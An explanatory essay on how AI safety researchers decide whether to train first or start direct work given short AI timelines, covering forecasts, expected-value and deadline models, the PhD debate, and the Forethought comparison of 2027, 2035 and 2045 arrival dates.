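# How AI safety researchers judge the value of their work when catastrophe may be only years away

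## What short timelines change for a researcher

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. Some researchers think AI may transform the world within a few years, and this belief affects ordinary decisions such as whether to finish a degree, which project to start and when to drop one. For example, a doctoral student in the second year of a five-year programme might be working on ways to detect when a language model deceives its users, and think there is an even chance that transformative AI will arrive before the thesis is finished. Three more years might yield a good method that nobody has time to use. Leaving now would mean giving up the training and the credential for a quicker project, which may turn out to be worth less than finishing the degree if transformative AI is decades away.

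The student's colleagues on the technical side test AI models for dangerous abilities, study the computations inside them, build monitors to catch misbehaviour, and look for training methods that give a model the aims its developers intended (a problem they call alignment). Policy researchers work on laws, technical standards and agreements between states. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from about 400 in total in 2022. These numbers are rough because McAleese guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety. At least one reader thought the total was much too low, but even double the estimate would be only about 2,200.

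The case for expecting a catastrophe starts from how developers make AI systems. They train a model and watch how it behaves rather than writing its aims into it, and whatever makes it behave well in tests may stop working once it is more capable than the people checking it. If AI speeds up its own development, there could be very little time to discover such a failure. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a view shared by many people in and around the field that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI. On this view, the feedback loop will quickly produce systems far beyond any human at virtually every intellectual task, and those systems will remake the world soon after they arrive. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined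 scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could trigger such an "intelligence explosion".

People disagree widely about how likely the catastrophe is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. He corrected Patel's introduction of him as someone who expects AI to kill everybody. A large panel of AI experts gave far lower odds in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if it progresses slowly. A takeover that killed fewer people would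 not count towards those figures, so different definitions explain some of the gap, though probably not most of it.

### Timelines and medians

AI safety researchers use "AI timeline" to mean a person's probability distribution over when AI will have transformative effects, with one percentage for 2027, another for 2028, and so on past 2100. Someone with "short timelines" puts much of that probability on the next few years.

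In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because it is useful for planning, and described it to the interviewer Rob Wiblin (2026) as "the deadline for alignment". Safety work must therefore produce results by the time such AI arrives. Other researchers put the deadline earlier, at the point where AI can do AI research by itself, because AI whose aims nobody had managed to verify would then build the next generation of systems.

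People usually summarize a timeline by its median, the date with half the probability before it and half after, which is easily mistaken for a predicted date. Ord's example is a distribution that Kokotajlo published earlier in 2026 and has since replaced, so only its shape matters here. Its most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Timelines nearly always have this lopsided shape, with a hump in the near future and a long tail, because AI can't arrive before today but could arrive any number of years from now.

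So the student's even odds fix only the median, and the student still has to estimate how the later half of the probability is spread over the years after the thesis. If most of it falls in the year or two after graduation, the degree has little time to be useful even in those cases. If it stretches over thirty years, the student has a career ahead in those cases and would regret skipping the training.

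### Forecasts in late 2026

The earliest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development much. The term roughly means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

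The biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues gave was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR judged that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues turned this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, that much acceleration by November had less than a 4% chance. Simple extrapolations of several trends then put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The evidence is serious but narrow, because it concerns one company. It is also uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, and the forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

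These forecasts change, which matters to anyone planning a degree. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder (AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The jump came three months later, so a student who had based a five-year plan on the August numbers would have had to redo it before Christmas.

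Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In the November conversation with Patel, Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about whether AI can keep improving AI research on a roughly fixed stock of computer chips and data, fast enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his middle 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

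The longest timelines come from the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked for the year in which most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work for no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, said 2047. The median respondent gave an 80% chance of it happening before 2100, and allowing for the other 20% moves the experts' median to around 2057.

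That panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate, and there is reason to think its forecasts are too slow. Panellists expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person three to four hours 80% of the time. A model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. These results make it hard to treat the panel's median as a reason for calm, although 18 months of benchmarks and revenue can't settle a question about 2050.

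Some of the spread comes from people forecasting different events. One company could have a superhuman AI researcher long before the economy is automated, and Ord thinks that even a superintelligent system might need anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. A safety researcher who fears the first event has an earlier deadline than one who fears the second, even if they agree about everything else. The student's forecast of even odds on three years falls between Kokotajlo's and Ord's, not far from Patel's. That forecast is defensible, but so are several others that would call for a different plan.

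### What makes a piece of work valuable

A simple product helps to keep the considerations apart:

$$V = p \times d \times w$$

V is the value of a project. The factor p is the chance that the researcher finishes the work and somebody uses it before the arrival date. The factor d is the difference the work makes if that happens, measured, for example, in percentage points off the chance of catastrophe. The factor w is the worth of whatever a catastrophe would destroy.

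Short timelines act most directly on p, and here the whole distribution counts:

$$p = \sum_t \Pr(\text{arrival in year } t) \times \Pr(\text{work in use before } t)$$

Someone who treats the median as a certain date counts only one term of this sum. A short delay that pushes a thesis from just before the median to just after it then seems to turn the thesis from perfectly safe to worthless.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the student could finish a project in six months and AI companies would take it up six months later. The thesis needs three more years, and then another year before anyone builds on it. The student puts the chance of arrival at 20% within one year, 50% within three and 60% within four. If both projects succeed, the short one has an 80% chance of being in time and the thesis has a 40% chance, so the thesis has to make twice the difference to be worth as much. On Ord's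 timeline, with about a one in five chance of arrival in the next five years, the thesis would need to make only some 15% more difference. On the AI Futures Project's timeline, it would need to make several times more, and even the short project would have close to an even chance of being too late.

A factor of two or three matters, but two research projects can easily differ by a factor of ten in how much they would help (d). A student who has thought hard about arrival dates and barely about d has probably focused on the term that matters less.

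The second factor reflects counterfactual value, the difference a piece of work makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another group would publish the same deception detector four months later, the student's contribution is to make it available four months sooner. That could matter a great deal if AI arrives in those months, and hardly at all otherwise. In a field of a thousand or so people, many problems have nobody working on them, which tends to raise d. But a fashionable problem may have five teams working on it, and later AI systems may be able to do some of the work.

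Extra work can't remove more risk than remains, so d also has a ceiling. For someone who shares the panel's 2% risk estimate for slow progress, that ceiling is two percentage points, split among everyone who contributes from now on. The ceiling is high for someone who expects catastrophe, but most projects seem to change the odds very little.

A doctorate produces career capital as well as a thesis. Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make later work more valuable, and the product above leaves it out if applied to the thesis alone. Career capital raises p and d for every later project, so its value depends on how much working time is left before the arrival date. Ord lists completing a PhD, foundational research and major career changes among the things that can bring large benefits, but only after some years. With even odds on three years, the student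 should expect a one-in-two chance that the career capital from a doctorate will contribute almost nothing to safety. Otherwise it may contribute a great deal, although a job at an AI company would also have built a different kind of career capital.

Most of the choices that researchers argue about involve one or more of these factors. Training first delays the work, which lowers p, and improves it, which raises d. Deciding which arrival date to plan for depends partly on the probabilities behind p and partly on leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if a particular date proves correct. Redundant research has a d near zero however clever it is, because other people or later AI systems would have produced the result in time anyway. When success looks unlikely, researchers disagree about how far a given effort shifts a small chance, and whether an enormous w makes up for a tiny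 shift. Between two safety projects w cancels out, but it matters when the alternative is another kind of career or more free time. The two years the student has already spent count in the formula only through what they make possible from here on, though a person may still find them hard to disregard. Strain lowers p, since an exhausted researcher finishes less, and it also harms the researcher in ways the formula leaves out.

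Most of the evidence on these choices is argument, made in essays or in models whose conclusions depend on assumed numbers. Forecasts are also judgements, although they can eventually be checked against what happens. Experiments on sunk costs and on ways to relieve strain were done largely with other groups of people, and hardly anyone has tested whether the results apply to AI safety researchers. A few surveys do cover people in the field. Some researchers, former employees and therapists have also described what they decided or saw, which is good evidence that a reaction occurs but not of how common it is. The most useful study would follow people who stayed and people who left and compare what their work was worth, but nobody has run it.

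## Models of whether to train first or start now

Toby Ord considered an earlier, more general version of the student's question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He asked which kinds of work on existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) are most valuable early on and which are most valuable later. At the time, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so Ord was planning for 25 years or more. Other writers have since addressed one part of the question, the value of training before working, with calculations about doctorates.

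### What to do early and what to leave for later

Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help against it. He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that policy work would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Her choice was reasonable, but if she had waited, she would have known better what to work on. Ord thought nearsightedness could plausibly make specific research in 2014 worth less than a tenth of the same research done closer to the arrival of the threat.

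Course setting is a reason to act early. If a movement is training specialists for one risk when it needs people who can work on several, more effort is wasted each year until somebody notices. Ord considered his own essay an example of course setting.

Self-improvement is also best done early, because a skill learned at 22 can be used for more years than one learned at 50. Ord's examples include a university degree, better time management and political influence. He counts only gains that last and take little effort to maintain. Organisations can also improve themselves, most importantly by becoming less likely to collapse.

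Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can multiply labour far more, since some recruits recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. The growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

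Serial depth matters when work has stages that must follow one another. Even with more builders, the tenth storey of a skyscraper can't go up before the ninth. If preventing a catastrophe takes a long series of discoveries, somebody has to start early, because adding people at the end won't speed it up much. Ord was least sure about this consideration. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, and an early start risks spending those years on the wrong problem.

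His advice for 2014 was therefore to recruit people and build up money, influence and skills, which could be used for whatever turned out to matter, and to leave most direct research for later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, earn the subject academic respect or give a movement a concrete focus. Over the following decades, he expected the best career advice to shift from recruiting and course setting to building flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work.

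That sequence assumes there are decades to work with. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years can already see the threat fairly well, since the dangerous systems would probably resemble the ones companies are building now. A degree or a new movement would also have little time to become useful. By Ord's reasoning, that person has reached the last stage and should mostly do direct work.

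Even in 2015, when short timelines were rare, Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when AI will arrive favours doing more direct research straight away. He reasoned that only people already working on the problem can prepare for AI that arrives early, while many more will have the chance to prepare if it arrives late.

Twelve years after Ord wrote the essay, a curator for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, brought back the Global Priorities Project copy and asked whether the movement had spent its effort well. Two readers who replied wanted more investment in growth. One thought the movement had repeatedly taken talent and money away from the projects that made it grow.

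In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, Benjamin Todd recalled that it had urged people to move into AI around 2016. He said those who did are now often senior in safety teams, non-profits and governments. Todd had kept building the effective altruism movement, and now almost wishes he had followed the advice more himself. He may remember the people who became senior more easily than those who moved in 2016 and found little to do.

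### The deadline model

The arithmetic about doctorates rests on a much simpler model than Ord's. Let T be the number of years until the arrival date. Each year of work has the same value if it comes before T and no value if it comes after. Someone who starts now can expect E[T] useful years, where E means the probability-weighted average. Someone who trains for d years first can expect E[max(T−d, 0)], which counts the years left after training, or zero if AI arrives before the training ends. The share of a career's value that survives the delay is

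$$\frac{E[\max(T-d,\,0)]}{E[T]}$$

If the share is a half, training has to double yearly output to break even.

Alex Lawsen, a careers adviser, did a calculation of this kind in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (2023). He used a forecast from Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, of when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median was July 2027, but the forecast gave a 41% chance of arrival after January 2029, six years ahead, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Excluding that 9%, a six-year delay keeps 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value. A doctorate would therefore be worth the delay if it multiplied someone's impact by a bit more than two.

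That 45% forecast is too out of date to guide anyone today. A six-year delay would now last until the end of 2032, and forecasters have seen nearly four more years of AI progress. Lawsen also warned readers not to take the Metaculus numbers at face value.

His shortcut also differs slightly from the formula. The fraction 41/91 is the chance that AI has not arrived when the delay ends. It equals the remaining share of value only if a person who reaches that point can expect as many further years as they could at the start. If the distribution of arrival dates has a long enough tail, they can expect more, and the delay loses less value than the shortcut suggests.

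Here is a full example, with invented probabilities and a four-year delay.

| AI arrives in | Probability | Useful years if work starts now | Useful years after four years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 5 years | 30% | 5 | 1 |
| 14 years | 20% | 14 | 10 |
| 30 years | 10% | 30 | 26 |
| **Expected** | | **8.1** | **4.9** |

The delay leaves 4.9 of the 8.1 expected years, or 60%, so training must multiply yearly output by about 1.65 to break even. If training tripled yearly output, those 4.9 years would produce as much as 14.7 years without training, compared with 8.1 for starting now. Training would still be the worse choice if AI arrived in two years or in five, which together have a 70% chance.

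More than half of the 4.9 years comes from the 10% chance that AI takes 30 years. If that 10% moves to 14 years, training has to double output rather than multiply it by 1.65. The answer therefore depends on a guess about the 2050s, however carefully a student estimates the odds for the next three years.

People can easily slip from a distribution of possible dates for transformative AI back to a single date. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave estimated that it takes about five years to become a research lead who can devise a research agenda and supervise others on it. He thought this training looked unattractive if transformative AI was likely within five years, but much better with a ten-year timeframe, which would leave five years to contribute. A reader objected that people often confuse "within ten years" with "in ten years".

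If AI is certain to arrive in exactly ten years, spending the first five on training halves the time left for research, so training must double a researcher's yearly output to break even. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years, training cuts the expected research time to a quarter and must quadruple yearly output. Another reader replied that research needn't be useful in every possible future, and that a doctorate might plausibly triple its quality.

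In *Broad Timelines*, Ord makes a similar calculation for writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance that advanced AI arrives by then at one in five, so the project keeps 80% of its value. He hesitated to write an earlier book because AI might be too close, but he is glad he wrote it. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

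All these calculations assume that people produce nothing useful while training. Lawsen considered this badly wrong for a doctorate, which he likened to an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American programme may consist largely of classes. If the trainee in the invented example produces half as much each year as someone who went straight to work, training has to raise later output by a factor of only 1.33. The student writing a thesis on deception detection already works on a safety problem and may lose even less. But people who go straight to work also learn, so the fair comparison is between a new graduate and a colleague with four years of experience.

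The admissions cycle adds to the time a PhD takes. According to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, someone who applies in the current round waits almost a year to start, and missing the round adds another year. Applicants can use that time, but a four-year doctorate would still end nearly five years after they apply.

### Does a growing field make early work worth more?

A reader of Lawsen's post objected that he had understated the downside of delay by valuing a year of work the same now as in a decade. The reader thought the safety field was growing by at least 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived. On this argument, each year of delay reduces the work's value by roughly that percentage, and a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade from now.

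The estimate of current growth looks about right, since McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply about 40% a year. If the rest of the argument is right too, it changes the worked example a great deal:

| Fall in value with each later year | Share kept after a four-year delay | Necessary rise in yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1.65 times |
| 10% | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 20% | 22% | 4.6 times |

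A doctorate that tripled output would be an easy choice in the plain model, a close call at 10% and a mistake at 20%.

Whether growth in the field makes later work less valuable depends on the mechanism. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done before the deadline. Each doubling of the total then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and the value of one extra hour is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total. On that assumption, a larger field later does not by itself make later work less valuable, because for any one arrival date, an hour now and an hour in five years add equally to the same total.

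Starting early still has an advantage. If catastrophe arrives early, the field will have done little work in total, so each hour will count for more, and only people already working can supply those hours. If the field has always grown by 25% a year and continues to do so, this effect increases the loss from waiting. The four-year delay in the worked example then keeps only about 17% of the value, and training has to raise output sixfold to make up for it.

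Early work is also worth more when it attracts further work. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, all growth comes from earlier work, so raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. The same effort a year later adds a smaller percentage because the total has grown. If the total grows by 25% a year, the value of that effort falls by exactly 20% a year, as in the last row of the table. The model fits recruiting and teaching best, and fits running someone else's experiments less well.

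Lawsen agreed that growth belonged in the model but listed effects that favor training first. One is nearsightedness again, since people working just before AI arrives will understand it much better. If most newcomers are junior, a person who can direct them becomes more useful as the field grows. A doctorate also mainly takes up the most junior years of a career, when people produce least.

Nobody has measured how these effects balance. A steady fall of 20% a year is hard to believe over 30 years, because it would make a year of work in the 2050s worth about a thousandth of one today. Over the next five or ten years, an annual fall of between zero and 20% seems reasonable. Even a 10% fall raises the necessary gain from 1.65 to 2.7 times, so the objection is serious, and anyone who relies on the plain model is probably underestimating how much is lost by waiting.

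### The case for and against a doctorate

Lawsen mainly argued that personal fit matters more than timelines. The value of a doctorate depends on how much the supervisor helps, how much freedom the student has, and whether the job the student wants afterwards requires one. Another reader agreed about fit but thought that shorter timelines should raise the standard of fit, so that fewer people take doctorates. These positions are compatible, because the forecast determines how much a doctorate must raise a student's output to be worthwhile, and fit largely determines whether it will do so. A poor supervisor could easily matter more than a two-year change in the student's median forecast.

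Gleave, a co-founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a doctorate is a good way to learn to judge research ideas. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising, so a student who takes an idea to a good supervisor each week gets far more feedback than someone working alone.

A doctorate also brings three to five years of funding and considerable freedom to pursue risky projects. Independent researchers usually lack a mentor. Engineers at AI companies learn to run experiments faster than doctoral students do, but generally work on other people's ideas. Gleave recommends a doctorate to people who want to lead research, and says it is not the best preparation for most other roles in AI safety.

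In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a researcher who left a German doctoral programme disputes much of this. The argument concerns timelines only where it mentions that a doctorate can take three to seven years. Its other points would hold if AI were 50 years away:

- Most academic papers have no effect outside academia, while a company's safety team can put its own results to use.
- Academics often don't know which problems are urgent inside AI companies, and they choose topics partly for their chances of publication.
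- Universities lack the computing power for some experiments and the access to unreleased models for others.
- Feedback is slow. A student may see a supervisor once a week, work mostly alone and wait months to learn whether a project succeeded.
- Doctoral students tend to be unhappy, which harms them and also their work.

In a reply to a reader, the same researcher called academics' limited computing power a medium-sized problem. Academics can show that an idea works on a small model, and they can study the inside of small models or build tests without much hardware. But a larger experiment depends on someone with a bigger budget liking the result. The researcher regularly dropped ideas that needed too much computing power.

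Gleave and the former student disagree about feedback partly because they have different doctorates in mind. Gleave is thinking of a strong department and a supervisor who mentors well. The former student's experience comes from a single country and, according to the essay, may not apply elsewhere. Gleave accepts that mentoring varies widely and that doctoral students' mental health is notoriously poor, though he suspects independent researchers fare about as badly.

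One of Gleave's readers went further than either, saying that many supervisors teach bad methods and some reward fraud. Gleave replied that even a mediocre programme teaches habits he often finds missing in safety research, such as comparing methods with a baseline, repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty.

Both sides cite careers as evidence. Gleave says most research leads at the large AI companies seem to have doctorates. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* cites two leaders without graduate degrees, the heads of the teams at Google and Anthropic that work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Neither observation is enough to tell how much a doctorate adds, because universities admit people who might have become good researchers anyway, as Gleave acknowledges, and two exceptional careers show only that it is possible to succeed without one. The guess that a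 doctorate triples research quality is no better supported.

The former student also makes a good counterfactual argument for doctorates. A safety organisation that loses one applicant will probably hire someone else who cares about safety. But a doctoral place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in the subject, so taking it can add a safety researcher.

Safety jobs are also hard to get. For someone without an offer, the realistic alternative to a doctorate may be unpaid independent research, and the example's figure of 8.1 useful years is correct only if useful work is available from the first day. People with an offer from a good safety team lose much more by waiting. They can also keep their options open for a while, although a doctorate is easier to leave than to enter.

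### Planning 80,000 hours when there may be 8,000

The name 80,000 Hours refers to the length of an average career. In the May 2026 interview, the host mentioned a joke that Todd's new book, also called *80,000 Hours*, should be called *8,000 Hours*, which is about four years of full-time work. Todd replied with three possibilities: an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, one in the early 2030s, or a plateau that could last several decades. He thought that, given enough time, someone who spends ten years working up to an influential government position might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

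On the invented probabilities above, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it raises yearly output at least about 2.9 times, assuming all years count equally. If each later year is worth 20% less than the one before, the required increase is about 27 times. Todd's whole range is well above the first threshold, but only its upper part meets the second. Both thresholds are too high for the official, who presumably does something useful during those ten years. Even so, a tenfold gain is a weaker reason to wait than it sounds.

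Todd's advice avoids a choice between a long degree and an immediate start. He suggests taking a crash course in the field, talking to people at organisations that might hire, and applying for both jobs and fellowships lasting three months to two years. He also recommends asking those organisations what would give an applicant the best chance of getting a particular job in three months' time.

The model strongly supports trying something short first. In the worked example, a one-year fellowship keeps 88% of the value, so it only has to multiply later output by 1.14 to break even. Even if each year is worth 20% less than the last, multiplying output by about 1.5 is enough. Many people could hope for that from a year with a good mentor, and they would also know more about whether they wanted a doctorate.

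*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes how people can compare training first with starting now. They write down their probabilities for artificial general intelligence in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make a plan for each date, weight what each plan would achieve by those probabilities, and choose the plan with the highest value (the "argmax"). The advice is for newcomers who adopt short timelines and immediately drop everything for urgent projects, without the experience to contribute much to them. A first-year undergraduate's best plan for 2027 may achieve almost nothing, so even a high probability of arrival in 2027 gives that person little reason to leave university. An experienced engineer with an offer from a safety team could do a good deal by then, and would give that up by going back to study.

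## Arguments about which arrival date to plan for

A researcher who thinks transformative AI will most likely arrive in the 2030s may still have good reason to plan for 2028. The value of planning for a date is its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives then. Suppose the researcher gives arrival by 2028 a 20% chance and arrival in the 2030s a 60% chance, and expects a year of work to remove four units of risk in the first case and one in the second. The expected reduction in risk is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units for the early date and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the later one, so the early date is the better one to plan for even though it is less likely.

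### Why early dates may offer more leverage

Cotton-Barratt put numbers on his argument that each hour of work counts for more if AI arrives early. In 2015 he defined early arrival as within 20 years and late arrival as in the 50 years after that, and collected guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guess was that early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But they expected the problem to receive ten times as much work in total if AI came late, so, with diminishing returns, each extra hour would be worth a tenth as much in that case. They also thought people in 2015 could aim their work about 1.5 times as well at the early case, because they could see it more clearly.

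$$0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 \approx 3.3$$

By these guesses, an hour of direct research does about three times as much good when aimed at the early case. But the guesses varied so much that multiplying the lowest answers to the three questions gives a ratio of 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also estimated that work that mainly attracts more work is about one and a half times as valuable when aimed at the late case.

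Early arrival also looks more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that for someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely, most of the danger may come from unusually early arrival. In a hypothetical case where AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 5% risk, early arrival accounts for six of the ten percentage points of total risk. A pessimist can draw the opposite conclusion, because if early arrival means near-certain disaster, effort spent on it may change nothing, and humanity has a chance worth improving only if AI arrives late.

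Planning for too early a date is also easier to correct than planning for too late a one. If AI hasn't arrived by the early date, people can usually switch to a longer plan, but those who prepared for 2040 can't recover the lost time if it arrives in 2028. Delaney makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years and can't be rushed at the end.

Trevor Levin, writing in the newsletter Multiplier, examined how leverage affects a career decision. Levin considers a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028, makes the graduate 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, and has no effect after that. Levin assigns each period a share of the important decisions about AI, rather than using the single deadline of simpler models, because people will make some of those decisions before transformative AI arrives and some afterwards. Levin takes the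 shares from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without weighting for leverage, a person who skips the degree can work on 60% of the important decisions by 2036. The graduate can work on only 45% of them but is 1.4 times as effective, which is equivalent to 63%, so the degree is slightly better. Weighted for leverage, the figures are 87% without the degree and 61% with it, and the degree would have to double the graduate's effectiveness to break even.

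Levin adapted the leverage figures from a 2024 survey that had asked a slightly different question, and admits they may be totally wrong. But the conclusion holds even with a multiplier well below three, because the degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. The shakier assumptions are that the student contributes nothing for two years and gains only 40% from those years.

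### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

These arguments leave out how good the future would be if people did avoid a takeover. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill added this factor in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from January. They compared three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development by itself:

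- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very likely build it, and improvements in software would drive very fast progress. The rest of the world would look much as it does now, with no binding treaty on AI. The safety field would have plenty of money and too little time to spend most of it well.
- By the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but China might have overtaken it, and today's top companies might have fallen behind. Governments and businesses would have had about a decade to get used to AI.
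- By the end of 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower, so safety researchers might be able to use human-level AI workers for some time before anything more powerful appeared.

Taylor and MacAskill then distinguished two ways to do good. People can make an AI takeover less likely, or they can improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, for instance by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power.

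$$\text{takeover impact} = \text{cut in takeover risk} \times \text{value of the future without a takeover}$$

$$\text{trajectory impact} = \text{chance of avoiding a takeover} \times \text{improvement in that value}$$

Taylor and MacAskill treated the value of the future without a takeover as the chance of reaching something close to the best possible future. They broke that chance into four steps, each of which assumes the earlier ones went well. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

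| Step | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

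The first entry shows how they reasoned. For 2027, Taylor gave China a 10% chance of gaining an overwhelming lead and the United States an 85% chance. Taylor put the risk of extreme concentration, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, at 50% if China gained that lead and 22% if the United States did. The total risk is 0.10 × 50% + 0.85 × 22%, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration.

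On Taylor's figures the future is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and on MacAskill's 54% more. They summarise this as 30–50%. The 2035 future also beats the 2045 one, by 93% and 58% respectively. (Taylor's four entries for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would reduce the 93% to about 75%.)

They attribute the lower value in 2027 mainly to extreme concentration of power, and in 2045 mainly to the growing influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. Yet the row for extreme concentration makes a difference of only 5–8% between 2027 and 2035. Most of the 30–50% gap comes from the rows they trusted least, those on values and reflection, which partly capture milder concentrations of power. Taylor called the entries in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt "particularly un-confident" about the reflection row.

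Taken at face value, this means that someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have clearly more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points there. By design, this threshold ignores how likely each date is. A researcher who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should plan for 2027 if they could cut risk by more than 0.75 points in that case.

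Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass the threshold, because the field would run short of skilled people before it ran short of money. Funders, however, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027, whereas by 2035 they could build up organisations gradually and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI researchers. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders to concentrate on dates nearer 2035. For people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, they tentatively suggest dates around 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late, which makes improvements more likely to matter. They couldn't tell whether improvements would also be easier to make.

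Forethought labels this work a rough research note. Taylor and MacAskill had expected the future to look best on long timelines, but by the end they thought that if they redid the estimates on another day, it could easily look best on short ones. If it did, experienced researchers would have even more reason to plan for an early date.

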